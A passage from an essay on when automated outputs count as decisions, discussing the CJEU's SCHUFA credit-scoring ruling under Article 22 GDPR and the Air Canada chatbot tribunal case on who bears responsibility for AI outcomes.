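Whether a decision has taken place also matters in law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted this article in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

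The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

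The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA does not have to explain the logic of its score, and the lender can't explain it because it lacks the information.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract (quoted in *The Rating of a Natural Person's Creditworthiness by a Credit Rating Agency*, 2024). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the obligations of Article 22 therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

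This reasoning resembles the test of when an outcome becomes settled. Once the score was low, a refusal was almost certain, even though the lender, a separate organisation, had not yet issued it. The reasoning also shows that a probability can count as a decision because of how people use it. If the lender had ignored the score, it would have been only a forecast.

The Court left the German court to determine whether German law provided one of Article 22's exceptions. The ruling also leaves unclear how much a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. In *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, TLT infers that a score to which lenders give little weight would fall outside the rule, and expects agencies to ask lenders for assurances that they do not rely on it strongly.

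The ruling also does not address whether a machine deliberates. A simple table that converted income and address into a score could count as making a decision if lenders relied on it. In the terms used earlier, the law requires little more than selection with serious consequences for a person. It might apply to a language model that screens job applications, since the regulation gives online recruitment as an example. It probably does not apply to a model that refuses a refund on a kettle, because the effect on the customer is not serious enough.

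### Who answers for the outcome

Some people worry that saying "the AI decided" hides who is responsible, and companies have tried to avoid responsibility this way. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could fly first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline refused to pay it. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

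However, denying that one made a decision can hide responsibility just as well. SCHUFA avoided explaining its score by saying that it had not decided anything. The Court called the score a decision, which gave the company duties it would otherwise have escaped. This worked because the Court attributed the decision to the company, not to its software.

A shop can be responsible for a decision its AI model makes, just as it is for its clerks' decisions. If the model has some responsibility too, the shop need not have less. This matters for List's argument because, as he notes, many people treat free will as a precondition for moral responsibility, so the argument might seem to shift blame towards machines. The practical danger is that saying only "the AI refused your refund" leaves out the people involved. The shop should also tell the customer that it set the 30-day limit, allowed the model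 to refuse without a human check, and can still reverse the refusal.
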